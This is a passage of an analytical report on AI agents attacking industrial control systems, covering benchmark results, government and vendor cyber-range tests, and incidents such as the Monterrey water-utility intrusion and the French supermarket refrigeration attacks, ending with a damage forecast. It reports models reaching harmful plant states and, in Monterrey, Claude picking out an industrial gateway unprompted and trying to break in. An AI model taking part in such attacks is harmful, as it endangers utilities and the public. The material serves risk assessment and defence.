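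The agents used feedback to decide what to do next, and better feedback helped. On the two easier controllers, the researchers repeated 90 runs with a fuller view of the process, including intermediate measurements and the state of the control loop. As mentioned earlier, success rose from 44.2% (38 of 86 runs with a relevant change) to 64.0% (57 of 89). The paper in one place calls this an increase of about 20%, but it is 20 percentage points, or about 45% in relative terms. Agents read data from the controller in all 90 runs with either view, so the gain came almost entirely from handling the process better.

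If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 5 to 34 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 90 runs came from only six pairings of controller and process, and the test left out the single tank. All agents had at least a limited view, so the experiment does not show how an agent would perform without feedback.

An attacker who can see a plant's detailed operating data may therefore do more with the same access. Zhou and colleagues recommend that plants let staff see such data without automatically giving them permission to change anything, but they did not test this or any other defence.

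### A script with inside knowledge

The researchers checked every pairing before testing agents on it. They let the process run for an hour without interference to confirm that it never reached the harmful state on its own. The agents' results therefore don't need to be corrected for ordinary accidents, unlike those from the driving simulations. The researchers also ran a script written with full knowledge of the set-up, including which values to change, and accepted a pairing only if the script met the harmful goal. It did so in all 16.

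The script resembles one of the baselines described earlier, a fixed attack by someone who knows the plant. But the researchers did not score it over repeated runs as a competitor, and they would have excluded any pairing in which it failed, so its perfect record is partly a result of the study's design.

The comparison still suggests that the agents partly replaced the script's inside knowledge but did not exceed what that knowledge could achieve. The script had already reached every goal that an agent reached. The goals were also all-or-nothing, so the test could not have measured more harm from an agent than from the script. GPT 5.5 reached the same result as the script in 79% of its runs without being told how the set-up worked. Eight of its ten failures came before it had made a relevant change, so it mostly failed at communicating with the controller and finding the right value.

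In about half an hour of running time, a general-purpose model supplied much of the hacking skill and engineering knowledge that Cary and Cebul thought such an attack needed, which is a large gain for an attacker with no engineer. An intelligence service that already has the plant's drawings and staff to write the script would mainly save preparation time, which PLCBench did not compare.

Two comparisons are missing. Testing an agent with the same information as the script would show whether deciding during an attack adds anything to deciding beforehand. Testing a program that changed values at random would show how much of the agents' success required intelligence. It may not have required much, since 97% of the runs that changed something changed something relevant.

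### How far PLCBench resembles a plant

PLCBench leaves out the work of gaining access, and its rule for accepting pairings also excludes every installation whose protection would have made the goal impossible. The 31.3% success rate therefore applies only to set-ups that the researchers already knew could be attacked, and it would be lower across plants in general.

The only protection the pairings had was part of the controller program that the agents were attacking. A plant with a separate safety system would be a harder target, and Zhou and colleagues recommend one where the consequences justify it. The test also had no operators. In 40 runs, an agent kept the process abnormal for five seconds but then failed to hold the full goal. An alert operator might have turned some of the 75 successes into failures of this kind, but nobody has measured how many.

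The simulated processes were small, and some were well known. Engineers have used the four connected tanks as a laboratory exercise since at least 2000, so the models may have been trained on textbooks and papers that describe them. A model that handles a textbook process well may do worse in a plant with decades of undocumented changes.

The harm was also mild. A tank that is too full for 30 seconds usually causes no damage, and PLCBench counted a run as a success even if the process recovered afterwards. This is a looser standard than conversion, so its 31.3%, or even its 79%, is closer to an upper limit on conversion in these set-ups than to an estimate of it.

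The test probably understated the agents' abilities in other ways too. GPT 5.5 had 28 successes after 50 actions and 38 after 100, so allowing more actions might have produced more successes. The rules limited how quickly agents could send commands and which of the controller's functions they could use. The researchers counted a model's refusal to take part as a failure, so a low score may partly reflect safety training.

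The models have also improved since the test. OpenAI alone now has GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, all newer than GPT 5.5, the best model tested. PLCBench cannot measure much of that improvement because a perfect score would be only 1.26 times GPT 5.5's. The more likely change is that weaker and cheaper models will catch up with GPT 5.5, which would let more attackers use AI agents against industrial controllers.

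### A simulated industrial network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) starts its tests at an earlier stage of an attack. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete a chain of steps to reach a goal. One range imitates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March 2026, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The most recent models were the first to complete any steps reliably on the industrial range, but they averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run completed more than three. Progress was much clearer on a separate 32-step range that imitates a company network, where the average rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 over the same 18 months.

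In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete the industrial range, which AISI calls Cooling Tower. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck on the range's ordinary office technology. The same caution may apply to the March averages. A model that fails early in a chain doesn't reach the later steps, so a low step count on such a range is poor evidence about its knowledge of industrial processes.

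By May, a newer version of the same model had completed all seven steps in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Even if the other seven attempts had failed at the first step, it would have averaged 2.1 steps, well above the 1.4 of a few months earlier. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The newer version kept the same model name, so an analyst who tracks only product releases would have missed the improvement.

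AISI found that models completed more steps when they could process more text during an attempt. A tenfold increase in text improved performance by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at one limit might therefore succeed at a higher one, and attackers with more money could buy better results without more skill.

AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the models started with network access. The institute plans to add defences to future ranges. It measured how many steps each model completed, which has no fixed relation to harm. A model might complete six of the seven steps without causing damage, and a badly executed third step might stop production in a real plant.

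In December, AISI reported a much stronger result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). With their safeguards against misuse turned off, both models solved a range with tougher security and no deliberately planted way in, succeeding in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

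Despite its name, Zero Energy is a company network with no industrial process to attack. Many attackers reach a plant's controls through the office network, so the result suggests that the chance of control access has risen sharply for attackers who can use such models without safeguards. It provides no evidence about conversion or severity. It also makes the old obstacle on Cooling Tower look less important, because models that can break into a hardened company network would probably not get stuck on the office part of an industrial network.

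### Moving real equipment

In October 2026, the American consulting firm Booz Allen reported tests in which AI models moved physical equipment in an isolated laboratory. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that the models met every objective across eight scenarios on unfamiliar systems, and found other ways forward when blocked. Starting from a compromised point at the edge of the network, the models reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

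Townsend ties the 16-minute figure only to reaching the control network, while Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, gives the impression that it also covered moving the equipment. Townsend's account is more specific and the better one to use. On that account, a physical effect would take 16 minutes plus the time needed for any later steps, which matters when estimating how long defenders would have to respond.

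Sixteen minutes is also hard to interpret without knowing how long a skilled person would take in Booz Allen's laboratory under the same conditions. The attackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 took months, but they had to stay hidden and may have spent much of that time waiting.

Even with success in all eight scenarios, the true success rate could be as low as 69% if the testers ran each scenario once and the scenarios were about equally hard. The results look much better than PLCBench's, but the two tests used different tasks and starting points, so the gap does not measure two months of progress.

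Unlike PLCBench, Booz Allen's tests included a physical machine that responded to the software, but they do not show that the software could have harmed it. Pumps, valves and motors move throughout normal operation, and a command that moves one of them is dangerous only if it comes at the wrong moment or pushes the equipment past a limit that the protection fails to enforce.

### Plans on paper

Frenos's study of attack plans covers an earlier stage than either Booz Allen's tests or PLCBench. The ten models received information about potential targets and had to plan the steps to reach specific objectives. Sabin reports that the study included nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at complete attack plans.

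If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made about 250, so the margin of error is at most about six percentage points either way. Chance therefore cannot explain why three models succeeded about 90% of the time while the three that Frenos rated as frontier models succeeded less than a third of the time. The models may have differed in skill, or some may have refused more often. Nobody outside the company can check because Frenos did not disclose which models it tested.

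The label "frontier" was a poor predictor of the results. The strongest foreign open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, produced complete plans in 36.2% of attempts, more than any of the three "frontier" models. The strongest American open-weight model did so in 5.2%. Open-weight models matter for forecasts because an attacker can run them without a company watching for misuse or cutting off access.

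Frenos's chief technology officer, Harry Thomas, said the company had used a fairly simple set-up and better tools might have improved the models' scores. He also thought AI's main advantage inside a control network would be patience, since it can map systems and look for weaknesses without the time pressure that people face. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already do this kind of reconnaissance without necessarily setting off alarms. Both men work for companies that sell security, and neither claim can be tested by studying plans, which generate no network activity.

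A plan can look complete but rest on invented details, as ZionSiphon apparently did. A reader who did not know the plant might accept such a plan from a model. How much a 90% success rate means therefore depends on how strictly the evaluators checked each plan against a real installation.

### Planning, moving equipment and causing damage

The four sets of tests cover different parts of an attack.

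| Test | What the AI started with | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Information about targets and an objective | A complete plan | About 90% of attempts, by three of ten models |
| AISI's industrial range | Access to an undefended simulated network | All seven steps of a simulated attack | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Booz Allen | A compromised point at the edge of a laboratory network | The objectives of eight scenarios, including moving equipment | Every objective met |
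| PLCBench | A connection to a real controller | A harmful state in a simulated process for 30 seconds | 38 of 48 runs |

Multiplying these figures does not give a reliable success rate for a whole attack. A 90% chance of a good plan, a 30% chance of getting through the network and a 79% chance of disturbing the process multiply to about 21%, but the three figures come from different models. The tests also overlap, since the agents in AISI's range and in PLCBench had to plan as they went along. Success at one stage is also linked to success at the next, because a model good enough to get through the network is probably better than average at handling the controller. Measuring the overall rate requires a test in which one model goes through every stage.

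Even that test would not measure damage unless it included equipment that can break. PLCBench did not evaluate equipment damage, effects across a whole plant or the response of operators. If, to use an invented figure, one in ten of the harmful states GPT 5.5 produced would have caused lasting damage in a real plant with its protection working, the agent's conversion would be about 8%. At one in 100, it would be below 1%. The fraction of harmful states that cause lasting damage changes the answer far more than the difference between a good agent and a perfect one, and an engineer who knows the plant can estimate it better than an AI researcher can.

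Software can also break things by accident. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack from one controller to another, and after hours of work the controller was unusable. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so a failed attempt may still disrupt a service. An agent that explores a plant by trial and error might therefore do some damage without selecting a target, and an experiment that records only whether the agent met its goal would miss that damage.

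In all of these tests, researchers set the objective and chose the network or controller to attack. The results are evidence that AI agents can increasingly supply the skill and general engineering knowledge that an attacker lacks, but they provide no evidence on whether an agent would choose a more damaging site than a person would, or a more damaging component in a plant with hundreds of them. The real intrusions of 2025 and 2026 in which attackers used AI are more relevant to that question, although there are few of them and nobody controlled the conditions.

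## AI in attacks on utilities, 2025 and 2026

So far, no publicly known attack from 2026 has involved both confirmed AI use and physical damage. AI did much of the technical work in an intrusion at a Mexican water utility, but the intruder apparently never reached the controls. Attackers spoiled food in hundreds of French supermarkets, but nobody has publicly confirmed that they used AI. The table lists the main cases, apart from the Israeli food plant.

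| Case | AI use | Who or what chose the target | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Confirmed | Probably a person chose the utility; Claude picked out the gateway | None |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August 2026 | Confirmed by US agencies | People, apparently from whatever was exposed | None reported |
| US water utilities, summer 2026 | Suspected | Unknown | Pressure changes and boil-water notices in some towns |
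| UK power plant, summer 2026 | Not reported | Unknown | Four-day shutdown |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Not reported | People probably chose the country; exposure probably decided the shops | Spoiled food and some fires |
| Campaigns in the FBI's December warning | Confirmed | People | None reported |

### The base rate

Cyberattacks with any physical consequence are rare. In *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026) counted 57 worldwide in 2025, down 25% from 76 in 2024. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial networks, and Hale and Walhof work with ICS STRIVE, a public database of incidents.

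The researchers count an attack if it was deliberate, if it had a physical consequence such as a production stoppage, damaged equipment or an injury, and if they could confirm it with high confidence from public sources. The victim must also be in manufacturing, building automation, transport, heavy industry or critical infrastructure. An attack that reached only office computers counts if it stopped production.

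Under these rules, the count oddly includes a container ship that ran aground in the Red Sea because of false satellite positioning signals, but leaves out the December 2025 attack on Polish wind and solar farms. Ginter and colleagues call that attack a near miss because the power stayed on. The attackers ruined controllers, and equipment damage is among the criteria, so another team could reasonably have counted it.

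The fall from 76 to 57 attacks may be due to chance. If attacks happened independently at a constant rate, a change that large would occur about one time in ten. Attacks by governments and hacktivists doubled to 14 in the same year, a change that would occur by chance about one time in five. Ginter and colleagues attribute the overall fall mainly to a drop in ransomware. More gangs now steal data without locking the victim's computers, a large criminal service closed, and prosecutions may have deterred some people. They expect ransomware to grow again by 30% to 60% a year in 2026 and 2027. Waterfall has a commercial interest in predicting growth but none in reporting a fall, so its count is more credible than its prediction.

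The count also misses some incidents, perhaps many. Ginter and colleagues argue that victims cannot easily hide serious physical effects. They cite a survey of 330 people in industrial security, ten of whom reported that a security incident had stopped or degraded engineering systems within the past year. They treat ten as a small number, but it is 3% of respondents, and the same rate across 10,000 similar organisations would mean 300 incidents a year. The survey included accidents and minor faults, and its respondents may not be typical, so 300 is not an estimate of the number of attacks. The survey still suggests that 57 is closer to a minimum than to a total.

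### Careful selection or simple exposure

Ginter and colleagues sort the 57 attacks by type of attacker, but their descriptions allow a rough division by how the attacker chose the target.

| Apparent reason for the choice of target | Attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access or ability to pay (ransomware) | 24 | Jaguar Land Rover, the brewer Asahi |
| Unknown attacker, probably ransomware in most cases | 19 | The steelmaker Nucor, the tyre maker Bridgestone |
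| Exposed or weakly protected equipment | 4 | A Norwegian dam, a Polish hydropower plant |
| Many people, or an army, depended on the system | 7 | Russia's food-tracking system, Iran's air defences |
| Unclear | 3 | The ship in the Red Sea |

On this reading, about seven of the 57 attacks (12%) were on targets carefully chosen for the disruption an attack would cause. In those seven, people mostly chose a service rather than a component of a physical process. Four were attempts to overload an online system, such as the one that gives Russian truck drivers their routes. The American attack on Iran's air defences may have involved a carefully chosen component, but few details are public. Ransomware gangs also select their victims, but they look for companies that will pay.

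Only three of the 57 attacks hit a water or power utility. In all three, hacktivists used control equipment that the owners had left open to the internet. At a Norwegian dam, they raised the flow by 497 litres a second for four hours, in a river that can carry 20,000 litres a second. The other two attacks stopped a small hydropower plant in Poland and disturbed the water pressure in a Canadian community.

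The costliest attack of the year was ransomware that closed Jaguar Land Rover's factories for up to five weeks, at an estimated cost to the British economy of up to $2.5 billion. The attackers did not need to choose a component to target, because the factories stopped when the company could no longer order parts. Disabling the most important robot on the assembly line would probably have done far less harm.

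Ginter and colleagues found no public report of a truly independent AI attack on industrial automation. Even if none of the 57 attacks was of this kind, the true share could be as high as 5%. But 65% of the public reports lacked enough detail to show how the attack had affected operations, and such reports would be unlikely to mention AI. If only the other 20 or so could have revealed an AI attack, the true share could be as high as 14%.

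AI did most of the work in at least one espionage campaign in 2025, a Chinese operation to steal data. Ginter and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the steps while people supervised the strategy. The first well-documented attack using AI to come near a utility's controls followed within months.

### The Monterrey intrusion

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal utility that provides water and drainage to the Monterrey area, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files. They asked Dragos to help with the part that concerned the utility, and Dragos analysed more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

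The intruder had Claude plan the intrusion and build the tools, which Claude revised within hours when something failed. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. The methods were well known, and Dragos thinks the unusual feature was how quickly AI applied them.

The intruder entered the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that carries data between the control system and the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment. Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial systems, and the intruder had shown no prior interest in attacking one. Claude recognised the gateway, judged it strategically important because it might lead to the utility's operations, and looked for a way in, but its attempts to log in failed. Dragos found no further evidence that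 the intruder reached the control system, and the water supply was unaffected.

A person probably chose the utility, but Claude chose the gateway. The utility was one of a dozen victims, and most of the others were government bodies, which suggests a person's choice. Nobody got as far as choosing which pump or valve to attack, or when. Claude was exchanging messages with the intruder, who could presumably have told it to leave the gateway alone. In this case, software therefore made one of the choices in target selection, under a person's supervision.

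It is hard to judge how good that choice was without knowing how many other systems Claude ranked highly and whether it overlooked anything more valuable. If it ranked many systems highly, it could have included the right one by chance. There is also no measured human baseline. Dragos says that Claude identified the gateway within hours and that a person working by hand would typically need considerably longer, but an industrial engineer looking at the same server would presumably have recognised it at once.

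Without AI, an intruder with no knowledge of industrial systems might have passed over the gateway and gone on stealing records. Of the four factors, Claude probably increased the number of attempts, by adding one on a control system that would not otherwise have happened. It did not raise the chance of access, because a password stopped it. It therefore could not affect conversion or severity. If many intruders who want data use similar tools, such unplanned attempts could become common, even if each is unlikely to succeed.

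Dragos based its judgment that attackers do not yet use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure on investigations such as this one. The company added that current models offer no new industrial capabilities but make industrial systems more visible to intruders already in the office network. The judgment appears to date from early May 2026, since OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is dated 7 May.

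Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and would gain from exaggerating the threat, so its caution is fairly credible. But its judgment covers only what its investigators had seen, and it is seven months old. The models that did best in the laboratory tests of industrial controllers and company networks were very new then or had not yet come out.

### Scripts and water utilities in the summer of 2026

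The US advisory of 19 August concerned an active campaign against Siemens controllers. According to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, the agencies said that AI had sharply reduced the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts. They did not name the attackers, but judged that the campaign was probably long-term reconnaissance to prepare for physical effects later. The advisory is good evidence of AI use, but it reports no physical damage from the scripts.

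The advisory also provides little evidence that AI chose the targets. The attackers looked for controllers reachable from the internet. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that most owners do not know about such exposure because an outside supplier created it. If so, suppliers' mistakes largely determine which sites are attacked. A water utility and a farm may both become targets because they used the same contractor.

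About two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, and officials suspected Iranian groups. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. It describes the disruption as limited and mentions no broken equipment. Conversion counts only lasting effects, so it was zero in these attacks if nothing broke.

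Estimates of the harm depend on whether an analyst counts boil-water notices as interruptions. Having to boil water harms a household, but the cause is partly officials' caution. Under Peterson's Impacted People Days, a three-day notice in a town of 10,000 people would score 30,000 if it counts as an interruption and zero if it does not.

It is unclear whether hackers used AI in these attacks. The main reason to suspect it is that the type of controller in the August advisory also played a key role in the water attacks. But the controller is common, and the agencies described the Siemens activity as one part of a wider threat. In July, they had warned that Iran-linked hackers were attacking controllers from several other makers. Neither Greig nor Sabin reports any finding that an AI-written script changed the water pressure in a town.

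Even less is known about the attack on the British power plant. Sabin cites a report in the Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers broke into the plant and prompted a four-day shutdown around the time the American attacks began. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices the attackers reached are not public. It is also uncertain whether the attackers stopped the plant or the operators did so as a precaution. Only a shutdown by the attackers would reveal much about their ability to choose a component. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the British and American attacks.

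Experts disagree somewhat about what AI changes. Mueller says attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could attack it, and others told Sabin that AI lowers the time, cost and skill required. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace thinks AI adds speed and reach, but that the underlying problem is still exposed equipment and the difficulty of updating it. Both views fit the summer's events. Faster preparation would let attackers reach more of the exposed sites, which would still be easy targets because of their exposure.

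Some groups appear to be preparing more carefully. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* quotes Dragos's annual report, which found that several groups had moved from exploring industrial networks to learning how to disrupt the processes those networks control. Dragos thinks their superiors are telling them to "prepare to act". Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries that AI could give hacktivists the same understanding, because it can absorb public drawings and manuals. The Monterrey case partly supports her concern, since Claude supplied knowledge that the intruder lacked, though not about a particular plant.

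### Refrigeration in French supermarkets

The October attacks in France did the most visible damage in this group. Most accounts date them to the night of Sunday, 11 October. CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* reports fires as well as spoiled food.

Estimates of the number of shops affected vary. Le Monde Informatique's *Une cyberattaque perturbe les installations frigorifiques de centaines de supermarchés* gives 300 Intermarché and Netto shops and fewer than 100 U shops. CNA's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) gives a total of more than 400. A later article, *Une faille de sécurité dans des réfrigérateurs*, gives 700 shops and losses of several million euros. If "several million" means three to nine million, the average loss across 400 to 700 shops was between about €4,000 and €23,000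 a shop.

Associated Press' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026) reported on 14 October that Dutch shops were also dealing with the aftermath of the attacks. On 2 and 3 November, a second wave reached Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Sweden, Ireland, Germany and Italy, according to Lazzaroni's *Deux groupes de hackers prorusses revendiquent les cyberattaques des frigos* (2026).

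Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, claimed responsibility on 4 November. Lazzaroni considers the claim unproven, but notes that both groups had taken an interest in such equipment before October. RTL's *Cyberattaque des frigos* (2026) reports that five days later, Paris prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into the head of an Iranian group called Shahid Kaveh. i24NEWS's *France opens probe into suspected Iran-directed cyberattacks on supermarket fridges* (2026) describes the suspects as leaders of an alleged cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said the Guards had carried out the attack, according to *La France accuse l'Iran d'une cyberattaque contre les rayons réfrigérés des supermarchés*. A government's attribution deserves more weight than a claim by groups that benefit from publicity, though the judicial investigation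 has only begun.

The attack probably involved little careful selection of individual shops. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* reports that more than 1,300 web control panels for this equipment had been open to the public for months, and that 85% of them ran outdated software with known flaws. France had more than half of the world's exposed panels. If each shop had one panel, the 400 to 700 shops would account for at least 30% of those exposed in France. An attacker who targeted any accessible panel would produce roughly this pattern.

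The attackers probably chose France deliberately. If they had struck exposed panels worldwide at random, and France had only slightly more than half of them, nearly half the victims would have been elsewhere. The first reports came only from France and the Netherlands, but this is moderate evidence at best because shops elsewhere may have been slower to notice or report a problem. The attackers may also have chosen a Sunday night because few people would be in the shops, which would not require AI.

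The base rate depends strongly on counting rules. Ginter and colleagues include building automation but leave out retail stores, so they might not count the French attacks. If they did, they might count the first wave as one attack or as several hundred. If the wave hit 400 shops, counting each shop separately would give seven times the worldwide total for 2025, without any change in how attackers choose targets.

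### The FBI's December warning

The most recent official evidence of automated attacks is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), a presidential order tells agencies to use the new term.

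The FBI describes campaigns since at least October in which attackers used AI tools to automate intrusions, from the first survey of a network to the theft of data. These stages come before any attack on a physical process. The affected sectors include government and law enforcement, which officials classify as critical infrastructure even though systems such as police databases don't control machinery. The warning is therefore not evidence of AI attacks on power plants or waterworks. Skinner adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, including some at critical infrastructure organisations.

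People still pick the targets and supervise the tools, according to a summary in ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which also notes that the FBI gives no number of incidents. One of the tools, ARTEX, is an open-source program for testing network security that attackers began to abuse within weeks of its release in July. A count found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the program disappeared from GitHub in October. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count reflects the tool's spread rather than the number of attacks. Its spread could still lead to more attempted attacks on utilities, even if people still choose every target.

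### Why AI use is hard to confirm

Investigators could confirm what AI did in Monterrey because they had the intruder's files, which they rarely have. A controller receives the same command whether a person or a model wrote the script that sent it, so evidence from a victim's plant may not show whether the attacker used AI. The lack of confirmed AI use in the American water attacks, the British shutdown and the French supermarkets is therefore weak evidence that the attackers worked without it.

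Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators confirm AI use in only one in five of the attacks that involve it. Even if the attackers had used AI in all three of these cases, there would be about a 50% chance that nobody had confirmed it in any of them. If investigators could confirm it four times in five, that chance would be below 1%, and the lack of any confirmation would be strong evidence that the attackers had not used AI in all three.

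Reports may also overstate AI's role. Security companies sell more when customers fear AI, and an attack may be labeled "AI-enabled" because someone used a chatbot to write a deceptive email. Confirming that AI chose the target is even harder because it requires a record of the decision, such as Claude's assessment of the gateway in Monterrey.

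## Using the evidence in a forecast

Investigators can seldom show what AI did in a real attack, so an analyst can't determine from incident records alone how much damage autonomous target selection adds. The analyst can instead estimate the four factors of expected damage separately, using the evidence that suits each one, and multiply them. The analyst should first specify the country, period, attackers and baseline, because an estimate that suits a hacktivist may be badly wrong for an intelligence service.

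### A worked forecast

The numbers in this example are illustrative. In a hypothetical country, attackers without AI make 400 attempts a year on industrial sites. They gain access to the controls in 5% of attempts (20), and 10% of those intrusions (two) cause lasting physical damage, at an average cost of $2 million. Expected damage is therefore $4 million a year. The table shows how this might change over the next 12 months if the same attackers, and any newcomers, used the AI agents available in December 2026.

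| Factor | Without AI | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 400 | × 1 | × 2 | × 5 |
| Chance of control access | 5% | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 3 |
| Conversion | 10% | × 0.8 | × 1.2 | × 2.5 |
| Severity | $2 million | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Expected damage a year | $4 million | $1.6 million | $14.4 million | $300 million |

Nobody has measured these multipliers in real attacks, so they are judgments, but the evidence makes some values easier to defend than others.

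The number of attempts has the widest range because AI makes attacks so cheap to try. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the research institute RAND solved a whole set of hacking exercises for less than $20 in AI fees (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). Intruders may also attack a control system they never planned to attack, as in Monterrey. But many people who could attack a plant have no wish to, and cheap tools don't give them a motive. The best evidence on the number of attempts is an incident count kept under the same rules every year. The fall from 76 attacks in 2024 to 57 in 2025 may have been chance, so such a count could reveal a doubling but not a rise of a fifth.

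The central estimate for access assumes that 15 of the 20 successful intrusions used equipment left open to the internet and five went through an office network. AI hardly improves the odds of breaking into exposed equipment, but it might triple the successful intrusions through office networks, from five to 15, which would raise the total by half, from 20 to 30. AISI's December result, in which models without safeguards broke into a hardened company network in every completed run, could justify a larger multiplier. However, that network had no active defenders, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), published in November, judged that models could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

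Defences are changing too. According to S&P Global, a US executive order of 2 June set up a channel through which infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But the expanding grid gives adversaries more to attack, a US energy official says in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). Tests against staffed, actively defended networks would change the estimate of attackers' access the most.

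PLCBench suggests that AI would greatly increase conversion for attackers who have no engineer and increase it little for those who do. If AI doubled conversion for the groups behind a fifth of the damaging intrusions and left the rest unchanged, average conversion would rise by a factor of 1.2. The high value of 2.5 lies within the one- to threefold gain that learned timing produced in laboratory tests. Conversion could also fall if agents bring in careless attackers whose trial and error sets off the protection. Tests with a separate safety system and human operators would narrow this range, as would reports of which intrusions broke equipment.

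Severity could fall if AI mainly draws attackers to small, weakly protected sites, or rise if it lets them attack many sites at once. The factor of 3.6 from the grid simulations doesn't help estimate this change, because it compares a good targeting rule with random choice, and skilled attackers don't choose targets at random. Evidence about repair times would change the severity estimate most.

### How much of the increase comes from choosing targets?

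In the central case, AI multiplies expected damage by 3.6. Murray and colleagues divide such an increase among the factors in proportion to the logarithms of their multipliers, so the shares add up to 100%. By this method, attempts account for 54% of the increase, access for 32% and conversion for 14%.

Without any gain in conversion, expected damage would be $12 million instead of $14.4 million. Better choices of component and moment work mainly through conversion, so they add at most $2.4 million. They probably add less, because some of the gain in conversion would come from getting the controller to accept commands. Choosing better sites could add more, through access or severity, but there is little evidence for that.

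Moving one factor at a time, with the others at their central values, shows where better evidence would help most.

| Factor that changes | Expected damage at its low value | Expected damage at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | $7.2 million | $36 million |
| Chance of control access | $9.6 million | $28.8 million |
| Conversion | $9.6 million | $30 million |
| Severity | $7.2 million | $28.8 million |

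An analyst with time to research only one factor should choose attempts, which public evidence covers poorly.

Several modest increases can multiply into a large one. If attempts tripled, access rose by half and conversion doubled, with severity unchanged, expected damage would rise ninefold (3 × 1.5 × 2), from $4 million to $36 million. Doubling conversion alone would only double it. A claim that AI multiplies damage by nine could be true even if AI is only slightly better at sabotage, so an analyst should ask for the separate multipliers.

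The full range in the first table, from $1.6 million to $300 million, overstates the uncertainty because it assumes that all four factors reach their extremes together. A common remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, which Murray and colleagues describe in their paper on method. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each range covers 90% of the plausible values, with the central value in the middle, and the factors are independent, the 90% range for expected damage is roughly $5 million to $70 million.

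The forecast also assumes that every attacker can use AI without safeguards. If only half could, and the rest gained nothing, the central multiplier would fall from 3.6 to 2.3.

### The rare disaster

The $14.4 million figure does not include the chance of a catastrophe. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, examines an attack that costs $100 billion. He estimates that to cause that much damage, an attack would have to cut power to some 100 million people for around a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of the worst cyberattack on a grid so far.

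That comparison is roughly right. A week without power for 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused at most about 1.35 million customer-hours of outages, so the hypothetical blackout is about 12,000 times as large, or about 4,000 times if each customer represents a household of three.

Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in which 93 million people lose power and the economy loses up to $1 trillion. That is ten times GovAI's figure for about the same number of people, though the two blackouts may differ in length. The cost at the top of the range is therefore uncertain by a factor of about ten, even for a fixed number of people without power.

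The historical record is weak evidence about how likely such an attack is. No cyberattack on a grid has cost anything like $10 billion in the sixteen years since researchers discovered Stuxnet, but at 95% confidence this is still compatible with a yearly chance as high as 17%. Van der Merwe's analysis of what the attack would require is a stronger reason for a low estimate. He found no single technical obstacle that AI could remove. The main constraint is the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

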